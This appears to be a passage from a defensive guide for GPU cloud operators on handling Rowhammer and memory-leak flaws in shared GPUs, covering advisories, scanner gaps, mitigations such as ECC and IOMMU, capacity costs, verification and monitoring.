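Cloud providers have been much clearer about other flaws. An August 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Google Cloud said it had repaired all affected hosts while they were running and that customers with managed virtual machines did not need to do anything. In *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025), AWS warned Amazon Linux users about critical flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, though that advisory covered software that customers run rather than AWS's own hosts.

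A provider that has said nothing about Rowhammer may have no vulnerable cards, may have already protected them, or may have done nothing. Customers should therefore ask in writing which GPU model they are renting, whether other customers use the same card, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and what the provider resets between customers. They also need to check how they share the GPU themselves, since some may rent a whole GPU and then split it among their own users with time-slicing, which does not isolate memory.

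### Step 3: match each flaw to the machines

The next step is to compare the list of machines with what researchers and vendors have shown about each flaw. For Rowhammer, it helps to separate cards on which someone has produced bit flips from cards with the same type of memory but no confirmed flips. OSG made this distinction in August, when it named the four models on which the GPUThor researchers had found flips and said that NVIDIA had not confirmed the A10 or RTX 2080 Ti as vulnerable.

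EGI SVG was less careful about which GPUs it called affected or unaffected. It described the flaw as affecting NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs with GDDR6, although researchers had demonstrated it only on NVIDIA cards. It also listed the A100, H100 and B200 as unaffected because they use HBM, but the evidence shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated the flaw on them.

#### Why scanners miss these flaws

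Many operators rely on a vulnerability scanner for this step. A scanner typically reads each installed program's version and looks for CVE numbers that apply to it. For the Container Toolkit flaws in AWS's notice, Tenable's *Amazon Linux 2023 : nvidia-container, nvidia-container-toolkit (ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125)* states that its scanner, Nessus, did not test for the flaws and relied only on the version number the software reported. Checking the version works well enough when a newer version contains the whole fix.

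A scanner that relies on CVE numbers has nothing to look up for GPUThor or GPUBreach. OSG noted that GPUThor had no CVE number, and EGI SVG entered "N/A" for both the CVE number and the severity score of GPUBreach. A company that ranks its repairs by severity score would not see GPUBreach in its queue.

When a protection is optional, a scanner that checks only the driver version can report a vulnerable machine as repaired. AMD's isolation mode for LeftoverLocals, for example, is off by default, so a machine can have the right driver and still leak data. Similarly, two A6000 servers with identical software may differ only in whether someone has turned on ECC.

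Operators can fill these gaps by giving such flaws their own tracking numbers, as OSG and EGI SVG do with their advisories, and by checking the relevant settings every day. The record for each flaw should state the safe configuration, for example "ECC on, IOMMU enforcing, one customer per card". Staff can then treat a wrong setting like a missing update.

#### Which machines to deal with first

Machines that run outsiders' programs should come first, as with driver updates. OSG also prioritized shared and multi-user machines in its May 2026 advisory on driver flaws.

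Flaws that have a fix usually deserve attention before those that do not. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that researchers at Wiz won $30,000 at a hacking competition with one of the Container Toolkit flaws, which can give an attacker full control of the host. An attacker would have little reason to spend days hammering memory on a server that still ran an unpatched version of the toolkit.

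### Step 4: choose mitigations

OSG's advisories of April and August 2026 show how an operator's advice can develop while there is no patch. OSG (2026) issued the first on 6 April, three days after GPUBreach became public, and rated the flaw high. It advised computing centres to avoid sharing GPUs between users who did not trust one another, keep drivers up to date, turn on ECC where possible, and limit and monitor access to GPUs. It also said that nobody had confirmed whether a patch would be available. EGI SVG, which had learned of the flaw from OSG, gave its members almost identical advice on 15 April.

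The advice to enable ECC was sensible at the time because ECC stopped GPUBreach. Updating drivers was less certain to help because the researchers had not named any version that fixed the driver bugs. The advisory also left out the IOMMU, which could block GeForge but not GPUBreach.

OSG issued its second advisory on 25 August, the day the GPUThor embargo ended. This time it told centres to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and warned that neither ECC nor a driver update was a complete fix. It also passed on NVIDIA's recommendation to use data-centre products where security matters most. OSG did not set a deadline, so each centre had to decide how soon to interrupt its users' work.

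The second advisory repeated NVIDIA's view that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" an attacker's route from the GPU to the host. Lin and colleagues gained control of a host with the IOMMU on, so turning it on does not guarantee that the route is blocked.

An operator has five main choices, and each leaves something open:

| Choice | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
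|---|---|---|
| Turn on ECC | Single bit flips, which the earlier GPU Rowhammer attacks relied on | Crashes and rare silent errors |
| Enforce the IOMMU | A hijacked GPU reading or changing all of main memory | Other programs' data on the GPU, and driver bugs |
| End GPU sharing | Customers reading or altering each other's data on the GPU | One user taking over the host, and data left for the next user |
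| Clear local memory in one's own programs | LeftoverLocals | Rowhammer, and leaks from registers or global memory |
| Retire the hardware | Flaws known to affect the old card | Flaws not yet found in the new one |

ECC and the IOMMU work best together. Administrators can turn on ECC with nvidia-smi and a restart, but customers may depend on their provider to offer the setting.

Operators may not have to end every form of GPU sharing to protect against GPUBreach, which applies to programs that share a card through NVIDIA's MPS. According to the researchers, it does not apply to time-sliced virtual GPUs, because these turn off unified memory, a feature that moves data automatically between the CPU and the GPU. The attack needs this feature to control where page tables are placed. Operators could turn off unified memory elsewhere too, but some programs depend on it. The researchers did not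 know whether the attack would work across MIG's hardware partitions or with confidential computing, so operators should not count on either to stop it.

If customers use a card one after another, the operator should also restore the host from a clean copy between customers. Otherwise an attacker who gains control of the host could still have it when the next customer starts.

Clearing local memory is practical mainly for teams that write their own GPU code. Trail of Bits suggests marking the memory as "volatile" so that the compiler doesn't remove the step that overwrites it. Checking that the compiler kept this step is difficult because few tools can analyse compiled GPU programs. A compiler could add the clearing step automatically, much as WebGPU adds its memory checks, but this would also slow programs down.

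Clearing memory at the end may not always be enough. Trail of Bits expected it to work because GPUs usually switch between users only when a GPU kernel finishes. But CERT/CC wrote that an attacker could also read data from a GPU kernel that was still running. If so, the attacker could take the data before the program erased it. The isolation mode is a better option for users of vulnerable AMD cards if their driver supports it.

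Retiring a vulnerable card is expensive and may be unnecessary, because an operator can often move it to a team whose members already have full access to the machine and use newer cards for outside customers. NVIDIA has said that the GPUThor patterns caused no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e memory, according to The Next Web. Those cards are therefore a better choice for shared machines, but attackers may yet find patterns that work on them. Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a whole memory channel after repeated failures. Lin and colleagues expect this to slow but not prevent an attack that relies on uncorrectable errors.

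#### The cost for 1,000 cards

Suppose a provider has 1,000 cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and its customers use all their computing capacity. Turning on ECC takes 3 gigabytes from each card, or 3,000 of the total 48,000. In their GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed AI inference by up to 10 percent. If every card slows by that much, the 1,000 cards do the work of 900.

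Any cards the provider adds will also run with ECC on and deliver 90 percent of their normal output. The provider therefore needs 1,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 1,111 cards in total, 111 more than before. All the cards together have about 50,000 gigabytes of usable memory, which is enough to make up for the lost memory as well.

This calculation treats a 10 percent slowdown as 10 percent less output. If each job instead takes 10 percent longer, 100 more cards are enough. With a smaller slowdown, the lost memory may determine how many extra cards are needed. At 3 percent, 31 cards would restore the lost output, but a provider whose memory was already full would need 67 to replace the lost gigabytes. Extra cards also do not help a program that needs 46 gigabytes on a single card, since each card has only 45 left.

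The extra capacity needed to end sharing depends on how many cards customers share and whether those customers can wait. The table is again based on customers using all the cards' capacity, with two customers each using half of every shared card.

| Choice | Further assumption | Extra cards |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on ECC | Output falls by 10 percent | About 111 |
| Turn on ECC | Output falls by 3 percent and memory was full | 67 |
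| End sharing on all 1,000 cards | Every customer needs a card at all times | 1,000 |
| End sharing on 100 of the cards | Every customer on those cards needs one at all times | 100 |
| Give customers whole cards in turn | Jobs can wait, and resets between customers take negligible time | None |

On these assumptions, ending sharing requires fewer extra cards than worst-case ECC only if customers share fewer than about 111 cards or can take turns. Taking turns suits training jobs better than chatbots, because chatbot users expect an immediate answer. A provider that ended sharing on all 1,000 cards would not need another 111 for ECC, because each card would then be in use only half the time and would have enough idle time to make up for the slowdown.

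The figures exclude servers, electricity and staff time, and they compare two different kinds of protection. ECC does not protect leftover data, and when sharing ends, a customer with sole use of a GPU can still attack the host. A provider with vulnerable cards and unknown customers would have good reason to both enable ECC and end sharing.

### Step 5: verify the mitigations

After changing a setting, the operator should check that the change has taken effect. nvidia-smi shows both the current ECC mode and the one that will apply after a restart, so the check has to read the current mode. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* describes two ways to confirm the mode: through the server's CPU and operating system, or through the baseboard management controller, a separate processor that administrators use to manage the server remotely. The second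 is especially useful if an attacker may already control the operating system.

OSG advised administrators to verify that the IOMMU was "actively enforcing" isolation, because enabling it is not enough. In Linux's passthrough mode, for example, the IOMMU is on but lets the host's own devices reach main memory freely. A cloud customer normally cannot check the host's IOMMU and has to rely on the provider's answer.

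For LeftoverLocals, running the Trail of Bits test as two different users is a more reliable check than reading the driver version. The operator should repeat all these checks after driver updates and repairs, because a replacement card may arrive with ECC off.

### Step 6: watch for signs of attack

OSG recommended monitoring corrected and uncorrectable memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and the replacement of damaged memory rows. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal a Rowhammer attack before it succeeds. On the ECC-protected A6000, operators have the best chance of noticing GPUThor during its long search for usable bits, because the search causes single bit flips, which ECC corrects and counts.

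Lin and colleagues warn that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. An operator who looks only at the latest total could mistake a stalled counter for a sign that the card is healthy. It is better to record the count every few minutes and set an alert for rapid increases. Tracking when the card replaces damaged rows is less complete, because replacement happens only after uncorrectable errors and silent errors don't trigger it.

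NVIDIA's driver writes the location of each uncorrectable error to the system log. Several errors in the same memory bank within a day could come from a Rowhammer attack or a failing chip. The server should send its logs to another machine as it writes them, since an attacker who gains control of the server could delete the local copies.

Trail of Bits found that a program exploiting LeftoverLocals could constantly read data left in GPU memory without an obvious slowdown, so operators can't rely on slow performance to reveal an attack. They can at least record which accounts used each GPU and when. If someone later turns out to be an attacker, the operator can use those records to identify whose work was on the card at the same time.

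When errors rise sharply, the operator should stop sending jobs to the machine, save the logs and find out which programs were running. If an attack seems likely, the operator should also restore the host from a clean copy and replace its passwords and keys. The operator should check the models too. Comparing their weights with a saved copy is not enough, since GPUBreach changed NVIDIA's library code instead. Running the model on questions with known answers would have exposed the damage.
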